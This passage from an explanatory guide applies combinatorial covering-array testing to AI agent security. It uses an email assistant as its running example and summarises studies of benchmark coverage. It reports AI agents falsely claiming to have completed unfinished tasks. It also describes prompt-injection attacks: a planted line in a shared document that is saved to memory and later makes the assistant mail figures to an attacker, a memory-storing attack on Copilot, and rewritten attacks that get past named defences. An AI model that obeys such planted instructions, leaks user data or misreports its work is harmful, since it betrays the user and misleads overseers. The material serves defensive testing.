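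The remaining triples combine both switches, memory and outgoing actions, with one other factor. The nine rows contain all four combinations of the switches, so every attack family is tested with all four. Each defence appears in every row under one of the first three families, so it is also tested with all four. The three rows for any one model or entry point contain only three of the combinations, but the reversed settings for forged context supply the fourth.

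The 36 runs take 3,600 attempts, one-twelfth as many as the full grid. Tuning takes 18,000 queries, five times the number of attempts and as many as the full grid needs, because the runs include all 36 combinations of attack family, model and defence.

### Impossible combinations

Some combinations cannot be run. Suppose the testers add a fifth attack family, an instruction stored in the assistant's memory. This attack is impossible with memory off. The grid now has 540 configurations, but 54 of them are impossible, and so is one of the 132 pairs.

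Three more runs, 400010, 411111 and 422210, cover all the possible pairs with the new attack. The total is 15 runs, again the lower bound (5 × 3). If the generator had not been given the restriction and turned memory off in 411111, the testers could not carry out that run. They would lose the only run that combines a stored instruction with model B, with a document, with the input filter or with permission to send mail.

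Testers prevent this by giving the generator a constraint, a rule that every configuration must satisfy. In ACTS, the rule could be

`Attack = "stored" => Memory = "on"`

where the arrow means "requires". Before IPOG starts covering combinations, it removes the impossible ones from its list. It then checks the constraints again each time it fills in a value or adds a combination to a run.

Constraints have to be checked together, because two of them can jointly forbid a pair that neither forbids on its own. If a stored instruction needs memory and the provider of model C doesn't support memory, a stored instruction cannot be tested on model C. Tsuchiya's example is a printer on which B4 paper requires the bypass tray, and the bypass tray cannot take thick paper, so thick B4 paper is impossible. The two rules leave 23 of the 27 pairs to cover, but the number of runs rises from nine to ten,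 because there are fewer ways to fit several pairs into one run.

Constraints can remove a large part of a test space. One benchmark in *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) has nine factors and 15 constraints, which make 42 of its 144 pairs impossible.

A wrong constraint can remove valid cases without any warning. Suppose a tester writes the rule backwards:

`Memory = "on" => Attack = "stored"`

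The generator now never combines memory with the other four attack families. This removes 216 valid configurations and four valid pairs but leaves the 54 impossible configurations in place. An ordinary injected instruction that happens to stay in memory would go untested, but the tool would still report complete coverage because it counts only the combinations that the constraints allow. To catch such errors, testers can list the pairs that the constraints exclude and have someone who knows the system check each one.

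Constraints should exclude combinations that cannot occur, not ones that testers think are safe. A tester who assumed that a read-only assistant couldn't leak data might exclude every read-only configuration and so miss leaks through links. One example constraint from Simos and colleagues requires all five gaps in an attack string to contain the same kind of whitespace. This cuts the number of whitespace combinations from 243 to three, but the tests would miss a flaw triggered only by a tab in one gap and a space in another.

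Some values are possible but cause the system to reject an input. ACTS lets testers mark these as invalid and puts at most one in each run, because a rejection caused by one could hide how the system handles another. For the email assistant, a message with both a malformed header and an oversized attachment might test only the header check.

### More strength for the risky factors

An array can cover triples among a few factors and only pairs among the rest, which is called mixed strength. In both ACTS and PICT, testers can define a group of factors and give it its own strength. PICT calls these groups sub-models. Covertable, another generator that reads PICT's format, lists `{ A, B, C } @ 3` as the syntax for covering every triple of values of factors A, B and C.

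For the email assistant, the testers might worry most about entry point, memory and outgoing actions, because together they determine how an instruction gets in, whether it persists and how data gets out. These three factors have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 triples, and the 12-run array above contains only some of them. But changing the last two digits of its codes is enough to include them all:

000000, 011111, 022200, 101210, 112001, 120101, 202110, 210210, 221001, 300011, 311100, 322211.

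These 12 runs still contain all 119 pairs, so covering the extra triples adds no runs. But if the group also included attack family, the test set would need at least 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 runs.

Mixed strength depends on choosing the right group of factors. If a failure requires a particular combination of three factors that are not all in the group, the array will contain that combination only by chance.

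### How the division into factors changes the guarantee

Whether a combination counts as a pair depends on how testers divide the system into factors. For example, *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. It degraded the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. That gives 20 versions of the image and 20 of the question, or 400 combinations.

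If the two factors are the image version and the question version, covering every pair takes all 400 combinations. If the kind and strength of each change are separate factors, there are four factors with 5, 4, 5 and 4 values, and 25 combinations cover every pair. But the smaller test set combines each kind of image change with each kind of question change only once, at one of 16 possible combinations of strengths.

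Wan and Wang ran all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions and four open-weight models, so they could check what any smaller test set would have missed. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and with each of the 40 single changes. At least one combination made Qwen2.5-VL fail on 155 of 540 such questions (29%) and Qwen3-VL on 170 of 658 (26%). Only about 0.5% of the individual tests of combinations failed, so an average over all tests would have hidden the problem.

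Testing only the 25 combinations with both changes at full strength missed 63 of the affected questions on each model. Testing all 100 combinations in which both changes had the same strength still missed 34 on Qwen2.5-VL and 37 on Qwen3-VL. Qwen2.5-VL answered one question correctly under each change alone and under all 25 full-strength combinations, but gave the wrong colour when a slight blur was combined with the second-weakest level of character errors.

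The researchers also compared ways to choose 25 combined tests per question. The table shows the share of affected questions that each one found.

| Choice of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random choice, but even the best of the 64 did worse than testing the strongest changes first. Many failures depended on particular values of all four factors, and pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee that those combinations are tested. The learned order did best, but it requires complete results from earlier models. Collecting those from the other three models would take at least 327,000 queries.

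Random variation explains little of this. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests on the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of the matched tests that had passed failed when repeated. However, the changes were ordinary image and typing errors, not attacks, and the models had at most eight billion parameters. The percentages may therefore not hold for security tests of larger models.

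Testers can strengthen a pairwise array where they expect trouble by merging two factors into one. For the email assistant, they could merge attack family and entry point into a factor with 12 values, such as "obfuscated instruction in a web page". Covering every pair would then take at least 12 × 3 = 36 runs instead of 12, and the runs would include every triple that contains both an attack family and an entry point. They could still miss other triples, such as model B with memory on and permission to send mail.

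## Failures that need three or more conditions at once

A test set can contain every pair of values and still leave out nearly half of the triples. Each configuration of the email assistant contains 20 triples, one for each way of choosing three of the six factors, so 12 runs can contain at most 240 of the 439 triples. The 12-run pairwise set contains 228 (51.9%), while 12 random configurations would contain about 42% on average. Testers who use the pairwise set will not see a failure that needs one of the 211 missing triples.

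### An attack that the pairwise set misses

One of the missing triples is a shared document with memory on and sending allowed. Suppose the assistant saves notes about the shared documents it reads, but not about mail from strangers. An attacker adds a line to a shared project plan saying that all quarterly figures should go to the auditor, at an address the attacker controls. The assistant reads the plan on Monday and saves the line as a fact about the project. On Thursday the user asks it to send out the quarterly figures, and it also sends them to the attacker's address.

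This attack needs the document to get into memory, memory to last until Thursday, and permission to send the figures. The pairwise set tests every two of these conditions together, but never all three:

| Runs | Entry point | Memory | Outgoing actions | What the attack lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Document | On | Read-only | Permission to send |
| 4, 9, 11 | Document | Off | Can-send | Memory |
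| 6, 8, 10 | Email | On | Can-send | A shared document |

The other five runs lack at least two of the conditions. The attack therefore fails in all 12 runs, although it could work in 36 (4 attack families × 3 models × 3 defences) of the 432 possible configurations.

The mixed-strength set in the previous section includes this triple, but it contains only 229 triples, one more than the original set. It gains five triples of entry point, memory and outgoing actions, and loses four of attack family, memory and outgoing actions. It also tests the document attack only once, with the input filter on. If the filter blocks the attack in that run, the testers still won't know what happens under the tool-call policy.

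### Updates that are safe until they meet

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this kind in agents that use their own experience to revise their harness. The harness is the software around the model, including its memory, prompts, reusable procedures (skills) and tools. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the listed bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the list. Either update alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

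The researchers generated updates with four published methods, one each for memory, prompts, skills and tools. They ran every test on Qwen3-32B, with no attacker. For each pair of updates, they ran the same request with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe without the updates, and was safe and could still do its task with each update alone. They counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates on and its actions showed that the violation came from the combination.

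The tests of three updates covered all eight configurations. A triple was eligible only if the agent passed in the first seven, which include all three pairs. A failure in the eighth, which combines all three updates, therefore can't come from a pair that was already unsafe.

| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Pair failures | Eligible triples | Three-way failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 of 600 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 of 540 | 15 (10.9%) |
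| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 of 182 | 2 (18.2%) | 9 of 637 | Too few to analyse |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 of 1,362 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 of 681 | 3 (0.5%) |

The totals are 43 pair failures and 18 three-way failures. They show that ordinary updates can cause such failures, but they are weak evidence of how common the failures are, which Zhang and colleagues do not claim to estimate. The 15 three-way failures in AgentDojo all come from 60 versions of one banking request to calculate a refund. They combine nine prompt updates with the same memory and tool updates, so they may have only a few separate causes.

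Chance could also explain some of these failures, because the paper doesn't report repeat runs of any configuration. If an agent broke a rule in 11% of runs whatever its updates, about 44% of triples would pass all seven earlier tests (0.89^7), and 11% of those would fail the eighth, which is the rate on AgentDojo. The researchers' inspection of the agent's actions makes chance a less likely explanation, but repeat runs would be a better check. Twenty-six safe runs of a configuration would rule out a failure rate of 11% with 95% confidence.

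All 18 three-way failures appeared with every update switched on, which is how a company would ship the agent. Testing the assembled agent could therefore find failures that developers would miss if they approved each update separately. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly. With ten versions each of memory, prompts and tools, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 combinations of versions from at least two components. An eleventh version of memory adds another 11 × 11 − 1 = 120.

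Zhang and colleagues therefore propose checking combinations while the agent runs. Their monitor keeps a list of combinations of versions that might interact, and checks an action only when every version in one of those combinations is active. It let through 3 of the 43 pair failures while checking 20% to 34% of actions, depending on the benchmark. Checking every action let one through. These results are probably optimistic, because the monitor and the benchmarks used the same criteria for safety. The researchers also tested the monitor only on pair failures, so it is unclear how well it would catch three-way failures.

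### Four hazards in one task

A different design puts every hazard into one task. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added up to four hazards to each of 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. They ran 16 models on each task with no hazards, with each hazard alone, and with all its hazards together. The table shows the average share of tasks that the models completed.

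| Hazard | Pass rate | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| A contact asks the agent to change the user's task | 37.7% | 31.8 |
| A record contains a planted instruction | 62.8% | 6.7 |
| Someone asks for a change in an app the task doesn't need | 53.6% | 15.9 |
| An action returns an error that doesn't show whether it worked | 56.6% | 12.9 |
| All hazards together | 31.3% | 38.2 |

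The losses from the four hazards separately add up to 67.3 points, but all four together lower the average pass rate by only 38.2 points. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since a task can fail only once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the separate losses add up to 125.5 points, which is more than its original pass rate of 92.5%. But the overlap is larger than this limit explains. If each hazard removed its share of successes independently, the average pass rate with all four would be 21.4%, not 31.3%, so the hazards seem to make many of the same tasks fail.

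Some models did better with all four hazards than with one. Claude Opus 5 completed 35.4% of tasks when the only hazard was a contact asking for a change, but 45.8% with all four. Lia and Dipta don't explain this. Perhaps the more obvious hazards made the model more careful. A test that combines every hazard cannot replace tests of each hazard alone, because one hazard may hide the effect of another.

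The researchers checked each run for seven kinds of failure, such as obeying the planted instruction or claiming success on an unfinished task. Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9% were new, appearing in none of the matching single-hazard runs, and 21.1% appeared in more than one. The remaining 60% appeared in exactly one, so they probably needed only that hazard.

The study ran six of the 16 possible combinations of four hazards, leaving out all six pairs and all four triples, so its 18.9% figure doesn't estimate three-way failures. A failure that appeared only in the run with all four hazards might need two of them, three or all four. Testers could find out by repeating the failed task four times, leaving out a different hazard each time. The failure needs all four hazards if it disappears every time, but if it persists in one of these runs, it doesn't depend on the hazard left out.

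Lia and Dipta also describe the 18.9% as an upper bound, because they match each combined run with only one run per hazard. Suppose an agent obeys a message in half of its runs, whether or not other hazards are present. Half of the times it obeys in the combined run, it will ignore the message in the matching single-hazard run. The study would count these cases as interactions, although the other hazards had no effect.

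### The evidence from ordinary software

The case for testing only pairs or triples comes mostly from ordinary software. Simos and colleagues report that most failures in practice depend on one or two factors and progressively fewer depend on three or more. The highest number they report for a real fault is six. These are general findings, and they don't give separate percentages for each kind of system. One likely reason is that programmers write rules with only a few conditions, so a mistake in a rule usually needs only those conditions to cause a failure.

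If this pattern holds, testers can find most failures with few runs. The system with 34 on-off switches has 47,872 three-way combinations of settings, but 33 tests cover them all, and 85 tests cover every four-way combination.

Some security failures fit the pattern too. Simos and colleagues analysed attack strings that had got past a web application's filter. All of them contained the same opening tag and the event handler "onError", a pair that a pairwise test set would have included. This is a single example, though, and the filter was ordinary code, not a machine learning model.

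One reason to be cautious about applying the pattern to attacks on learned systems is that fault records contain only the failures somebody noticed. Suppose each condition holds in one session in ten, independently of the others. A failure that needs two conditions can then occur in one session in 100, and a failure that needs six in one in a million. Users would report far more two-condition failures even if the software contained equal numbers of both.

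This bias matters little for estimating what ordinary users will experience, because rare failures seldom affect them. But attackers can create some of the conditions and look for victims who supply the rest. In the document attack, the attacker supplies the document and needs users who have both memory and permission to send turned on. If 5% of users have both settings on, an attacker who shares the document with 1,000 users reaches about 50 vulnerable assistants.

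Once a company has fixed every failure that its single-factor and pairwise tests revealed, the remaining failures will tend to need three or more conditions. Zhang and colleagues created a similar situation by including only triples that had passed every smaller test. On AgentDojo, the failure rate among eligible cases fell only from 14.0% for pairs to 10.9% for triples. On Agent Security Bench, it fell by two-thirds, from 1.5% to 0.5%, which is closer to the pattern in ordinary software.

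A learned model also has no written conditions that limit how many factors can matter at once. In Wan and Wang's tests of image and question errors, many failures depended on particular values of all four factors. There are still too few results like this to show how often learned systems fail this way. The software data are therefore a good reason to test pairs and triples before larger combinations, but they don't justify assuming the untested combinations are safe.

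### Predicting triples from pairs

If the results for pairs were enough to predict the results for triples, testers could skip the triples. Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, tried this with four image models and one language model. They altered each input in up to three ways, such as blurring an image, brightening it and zooming in. Each change had six levels, from 0 (no change) to 5. This makes 6³ = 216 tests:

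- 1 test with no changes
- 15 tests with one change
- 75 tests with two changes
- 125 tests with three changes

The score for each test is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If the changes act independently, the score for a combination is the product of the separate scores. For example, if three changes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 separately, the predicted score for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Testers can check whether independence is a reasonable assumption by using a chi-squared test to compare predicted and measured scores for pairs of changes.

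Changes often don't act independently, so TestifAI runs the 91 tests with up to two changes and trains a random forest on the results. A random forest is a prediction method that averages the output of many decision trees. It then predicts the scores of the other 125 tests. Skipping those tests saves 58% of the work. TestifAI also runs each test in batches and stops when the score settles, which raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on the four image models. (It made no difference on the language model.)

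The paper reports an overall error of less than 7%, and more than 90% of the individual predictions were within 0.1 of the true score. The error was larger for the 27 tests where all three changes were at level 3 or above, and the predicted average for that group was off by as much as 0.109. The researchers also tried four changes, which make 1,296 tests. Predictions based on the 171 tests with up to two changes had about the same average error as in the three-change experiment. However, the researchers chose the random forest's settings by checking its predictions against some real three-change results. Testers without such results might get larger errors.

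These results suggest that many combined effects are regular enough to predict from smaller tests. But the method cannot detect a failure that does not affect the results of those tests. The document attack, for example, never succeeds unless all three conditions are present, so a safe assistant would give the same results in the seven smaller tests. Any method that uses only those results must make the same prediction for the safe assistant and the vulnerable one.

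A low average error can also hide a few very wrong predictions. If TestifAI predicted a score of 0.9 for a test where the model's true score was zero, the average over 125 tests would change by only 0.9/125 = 0.007. Nine such mistakes would still leave the error in the average below 7%. Each score is also an average over many inputs, so a failure on a few particular inputs would barely change it.

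Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be wrong when higher-order effects don't follow from smaller tests, and they suggest running a modest number of three-change tests in that case. They also say the method doesn't apply to changes without meaningful levels, such as gradient-based attacks. If the results of a few three-change tests differ sharply from the predictions, the changes in those tests deserve more thorough testing.

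### Choosing the strength

Raising the strength doesn't always increase the total number of attempts and tuning queries as fast as it increases the number of runs. The table shows the totals for the email assistant, again with 100 attempts per run and 500 tuning queries per attack.

| Strength (t) | Combinations to cover | Fewest runs | Attempts | Attempts plus tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 119 | 12 | 1,200 | 7,200 |
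| 3 | 439 | 36 | 3,600 | 21,600 |
| 4 | 900 | At least 108 | At least 10,800 | At least 28,800 |
| 6 (full grid) | 432 | 432 | 43,200 | 61,200 |

Testing triples instead of pairs multiplies the total by three. Testing four-way combinations might add only a third more, because the triples already require all 36 tuned attacks. If testers use the same untuned attacks everywhere, the total would triple again.

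No published data establish the right strength for AI systems, so the choice has to depend on cost, on what the system does and on who can create the conditions for a failure. A reasonable rule is:

1. Cover every pair of values for all the factors.
2. Cover every triple if attackers can practise on the system, if it carries information from one session to another, if it updates itself, or if the company has already fixed the failures found by pairwise tests.
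3. If that costs too much, cover triples only among the factors that could take part in the same attack.
4. Trace the most harmful attacks step by step, and add a run for any complete path that the test set lacks, even if it needs four or more conditions.
5. If a triple causes a failure that none of its pairs can explain, raise the strength to four for those three factors and any others that could affect the same attack.

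The email assistant meets two of the conditions in step 2, because it has a memory and an attacker could open an account and practise attacking it. The testers should therefore use the 36-run set if they can manage that many runs.

Step 4 requires knowing how an attack causes harm. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, propose tracing attacks on groups of agents from the attacker's starting position, through the points where information or authority passes between agents, to the final harm. The same approach works for the parts of a single assistant. In the document attack, text enters through a shared document, passes into memory and leaves in an outgoing message. Each of these three steps depends on one factor, so the three factors form a triple to test.

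Testers who can run little more than the pairwise set could add three runs, coded 201011, 201111 and 201211. Each combines a shared document, memory and permission to send, using model A and the social engineering attack, with a different defence value in each run. These runs raise the number of triples in the set from 228 to only 248, but they test the document attack against each defence. At 100 attempts per run, they add 300 attempts, plus any tuning.

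If the attack succeeds, the testers should remove one condition at a time and repeat the test. This takes three more configurations: one with an email instead of a document, one with memory off, and one that is read-only. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for agents that work together. Their comparison can also reveal interactions that make a failure worse but aren't necessary for it.

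Testers also need to check that the conditions occurred together during the run. In the combined runs that Lia and Dipta studied, the contact's request reached the agent 77% of the time, but the planted instruction reached it only 56% of the time. A run in which the agent never read the instruction isn't evidence that the agent can resist it. For the document attack, the logs should show that the assistant read the document, saved the instruction and retrieved it in a later session that allowed sending. If any of these steps is missing, the run hasn't tested the attack, even though the plan included all three conditions.

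Hand-picked paths depend on what testers think to look for. In Lia and Dipta's study, prompt injection did the least damage of the four hazards, although it gets much of the attention in agent security. An ordinary request from a contact caused almost five times the loss. Testers should therefore use hand-picked runs to supplement a covering array, not replace it, since the array also includes combinations nobody had reason to suspect.

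## Measuring how complete the testing is

Testers often inherit a benchmark or add runs over several months instead of starting from a covering array. They can still measure the coverage of those runs by counting the combinations in them. This also shows which combinations are untested, although it doesn't measure security.

### Coverage as a fraction

Combinatorial coverage is the share of feasible t-way combinations that a test set contains. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as

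CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations in the test set D, Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones, and the bars mean "the number of". Impossible combinations count in neither.

The table compares two plans for the email assistant, each with 12 configurations. One changes a single factor at a time from a baseline, and the other is the pairwise set.

| | One factor at a time | Pairwise set |
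|---|---|---|
| Pairs covered | 70 of 119 (59%) | 119 of 119 (100%) |
| Triples covered | 130 of 439 (30%) | 228 of 439 (52%) |
| Different pairs, out of the most that 12 runs could hold | 70 of 180 (39%) | 119 of 180 (66%) |

Each configuration contains 15 pairs, so 12 configurations could cover 180 if no pair repeated. The last row shows how much of the testing effort went into new pairs. This measure is one of more than ten in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which surveys ways to assess test sets for ordinary software.

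An overall percentage can hide a large gap in one place. Testers can find such gaps by calculating the same fraction separately for each group of factors. In the pairwise set, coverage varies widely between groups:

| Group of three factors | Triples covered |
|---|---|
| Defence, memory, outgoing actions | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Attack family, memory, outgoing actions | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Entry point, memory, outgoing actions | 7 of 12 (58%) |
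| Attack family, model, defence | 12 of 36 (33%) |

A tester worried about the shared-document attack would look at the third row, which lacks five triples, including the one the attack requires. Qin and colleagues also describe a threshold version, which measures the share of groups whose coverage reaches a chosen level. In this case, 9 of the 20 groups of three factors reach a threshold of two-thirds.

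It also helps to count how many combinations depend on a single run. In the pairwise set, 71 of the 119 pairs do.

Qin and colleagues concluded that coverage of value combinations is a valid predictor of fault detection in ordinary software, after comparing 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects, including the text search tool grep and the compression tool gzip. But these programs normally give the same output for the same input, and their testers were not trying to stop an attacker.

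### Comparing the tests with real use

Ordinary coverage compares the tests with the testers' own list of combinations. Set-difference coverage compares them with another set of data, such as a record of how people use the product. If P is that record, the share of its combinations that the tests lack is

|Pᵗ \ Dᵗ| / |Pᵗ|,

where the backslash means "in P but not in D". A result of 0 means that the tests contain everything in the record, and 1 means that they contain none of it.

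Suppose the company ships the assistant with model A and the tool-call policy. Its logs contain every combination of entry point, memory and outgoing actions. They don't record attack families, so the comparison uses the other five factors. The pairwise set includes all 31 pairs in the logs, so the result for pairs is 0. It lacks 19 of the 51 triples in the logs, or 37%.

Suppose the logs show that the assistant also reads calendar invitations, which the testers never listed as an entry point. That adds six pairs, which combine invitations with model A, the tool-call policy, each memory setting and each outgoing setting. The tests include none of them, so the share of untested pairs rises to 6/37, or 16%. Ordinary coverage stays at 100%, because the testers' list doesn't include invitations.

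Cody and colleagues tried the measure on images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and its region in a second network's map of the images.

At each angle, some images had at least one pair of values missing from the training images. At 15 degrees, the network classified 81% of these correctly, compared with 96% of the other images. At 45 degrees, it classified 18% of the images with missing pairs correctly, compared with 49% of the others. Images with missing pairs were therefore harder to classify, and rotation alone doesn't explain the difference because each comparison uses images at the same angle.

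The overall percentage was less informative. As the angle increased, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the training images stayed between 5% and 10%. The share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose from 4% to 28%. Even that relationship disappeared when the researchers left out the map region, because the closed loop and the ink density barely change when a digit rotates. Set-difference coverage can detect a change in use only if the change alters the value of at least one factor.

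### An audit of prompt injection benchmarks

Several teams have published sets of prompt injection attacks for testing agents. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, measured what nine of these benchmarks cover together. They described each attack by nine properties with two values each:

| Property | Basic value | Less common value |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Untrusted | Trusted |
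| Number of parts | One | Several |
| Visibility to the user | Visible | Hidden |
| Wording | Readable | Needs decoding or translation |
| Trigger | None | Acts only if a condition is met |
| Lasting change to the agent | No | Yes |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of actions or answers |
| User's task | Disrupted | Completed |

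A published attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot combines these properties: it has a trigger, makes a lasting change and still lets Copilot complete the user's task. The attacker's intent was hidden in the visible text of a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as the user had asked, then asked whether the summary was helpful. Either answer met the attacker's condition, so Copilot stored a malicious instruction in its memory.

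Nine two-valued properties form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 144. The nine benchmarks together lack 19 of these combinations (13%). Most of the missing combinations consist of two less common values. The benchmarks lack 15 of the 36 combinations of this kind (42%), but only 4 of the other 108.

The 87% coverage is for the whole collection, and a single benchmark will usually cover much less. A large benchmark can also be narrow. Chang and colleagues labelled the 208,095 prompts from the email contest as just four scenarios, because the scenario determines the attacker's goal. Testers can easily fill some gaps by encoding an existing attack without changing anything else. But they usually have to change the benchmark or the agent's environment to test triggers, lasting changes or attacks in several parts.

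The count also depends on how people label the attacks. For example, Chang and colleagues treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, although both involve travel. Someone with a broader idea of "related" would label some attacks differently and might count different gaps.

The audit measured only pairs, but nine two-valued properties also form 84 × 8 = 672 triples. Each of the 19 missing pairs appears in 14 triples. A triple contains three pairs and could therefore be counted up to three times, so at least 19 × 14 / 3 ≈ 89 triples are missing. The real number could be much higher.

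### What happened when testers filled a gap

Chang and colleagues then tested whether new combinations of properties would reveal anything. They took all 40 user tasks from one part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and picked one attack at random for each. A language model rewrote each case so that the attack had a trigger, was related to the user's task, and changed only the content of an action or answer. A second check confirmed the labels. Of the 40 rewrites, 35 passed on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

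None of the 40 original attacks succeeded against the agent, GPT-5.6-Luna, with or without a defence. The rewritten attacks did better:

| Defence | How it works | Successes out of 40 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7 | 17.5% |
| CaMeL | Keeps planning separate from untrusted data and checks tool calls | 1 | 2.5% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's real task | 8 | 20% |
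| DeBERTa detector | Classifies text with a small model | 3 | 7.5% |
| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions | 3 | 7.5% |
| Meta SecAlign-70B | Replaces the agent's model with one trained to resist injection | 7 | 17.5% |

The defences also disrupted the user's work to different degrees. The agent completed 90% of the tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa detector and 27.5% with CaMeL. CaMeL's low completion rate may partly explain its low attack success rate, since an attack that alters the content of an answer can't succeed if the agent doesn't produce one.

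With 40 cases, seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 32%, so the one-case difference between MELON and no defence is too small to interpret. Chang and colleagues chose this model partly because the original attacks all failed on it. The success rate could therefore only stay at zero or rise, which makes the contrast look larger than it might on a typical model. The rewriting changed three properties at once, so the results don't show whether changing one would have been enough. But the experiment does show that a model with a zero attack success rate on an existing benchmark can still be vulnerable to attacks that the benchmark's designers left out.

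### How the same benchmarks can cover 25% and 80%

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks audited a wider range of attacks in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into 507 types. They placed each type in a grid of four attacker goals and six techniques, each technique defined by the layer of defence it gets around.

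They then checked which cells are tested by three main benchmarks. HarmBench covers jailbreaks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover indirect prompt injection. The numbers below are counts of catalogued attack types, and bold marks a cell that at least one benchmark tests.

| Goal | Plain instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
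| Get harmful output | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Extract information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks test 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. They cover about 80% of the attack types, however, because the bold cells contain 409 of the 507 types (78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45). Researchers have studied jailbreaks far more than anything else, so both the catalogue and the benchmarks contain many of them.

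The 25% is the share of goal and technique combinations that at least one of these public benchmarks tests. The 80% is the share of catalogued attack types that belong to a tested combination. An attack type can count toward the 80% without being tested itself. HarmBench, for example, has 18 methods, but the four combinations it covers contain 364 attack types.

HarmBench tests two of its cells, plain instructions and images, with only two or three methods each. Without those two cells, coverage falls from 6 cells to 4 (17%), and the share of attack types falls from 80% to 55%. Iyer and colleagues checked three more benchmarks, which added no new cells.

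Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because thorough jailbreak tests don't help a company facing an attack that runs up its costs. This is a good reason to look at the empty row. But giving every cell equal weight is also a choice, and the resulting 25% is not an estimate of how much risk the tests cover. Estimating that risk would require knowing how often attackers try each combination and how much damage they do, as in the weighted average described at the start.

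The grid itself is missing attack types for extracting information through indirect injection, which both InjecAgent and AgentDojo test. The audit also shows why some gaps last. In one published attack on service, a model used up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens but still gave correct answers. The six benchmarks score only a model's outputs. Adding this attack to them would fill a cell in the grid, but the tests could not detect its success until someone also recorded the tokens used.

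Chang and colleagues found that benchmarks cover 87% of pairs, while Iyer and colleagues found 25%, even though both audits include AgentDojo. Most of the difference comes from scope, since one audit covers only indirect prompt injection and the other covers it as one of six techniques.

### Listed and exercised coverage

All the figures so far describe listed coverage, which counts the combinations in a test plan or benchmark. Exercised coverage counts only the combinations that occurred while the system was running. A fault in the test software can make the two very different.

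Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, found such a fault in a prompt injection benchmark. The test software placed an attack in the agent's files or mail only if a description of the location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it placed nothing and gave no warning. The agent then did its task with the default content, and the software counted the run as an attack. Listed coverage was therefore complete even though 39 of the 43 planned attacks (91%) never reached the environment and at most 4 took place.

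The scoring was also faulty because it counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task needed the same tool. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs this way and got an attack success rate of 21.7%. The rate fell to 1.2% when he checked what the agent had done with the tool. The earlier reported rate for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was 62.8%. In the repaired software, the model read the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it.

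This is one independent researcher's work on one unnamed benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. He also warns that the attacks were not adaptive and that the 0% result doesn't mean the model is safe. But his distinction between a test that runs without errors and one that measures something is useful for any evaluation.

Shaw's software checks each test before running it and refuses to start if:

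- the place where the attack should go doesn't exist
- the user's task would never lead the agent to read that place
- the attacker's goal is impossible with the tools and data available
- the user's task is itself impossible in that environment.

These checks can't show what the agent will do, so testers also need the logs described in the previous section.

A defence can also prevent a run from exercising a combination it lists. In the pairwise set for the email assistant, four runs have the input filter on. Suppose the filter blocks every attack in those runs. Of the 119 pairs, 105 don't involve the filter, but 17 of these appear only in the four blocked runs. Exercised coverage is then 88/105, or 84%, although listed coverage is 100%. The testers can exercise the 17 missed pairs by repeating the four runs with the filter off.

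### What a high percentage can hide

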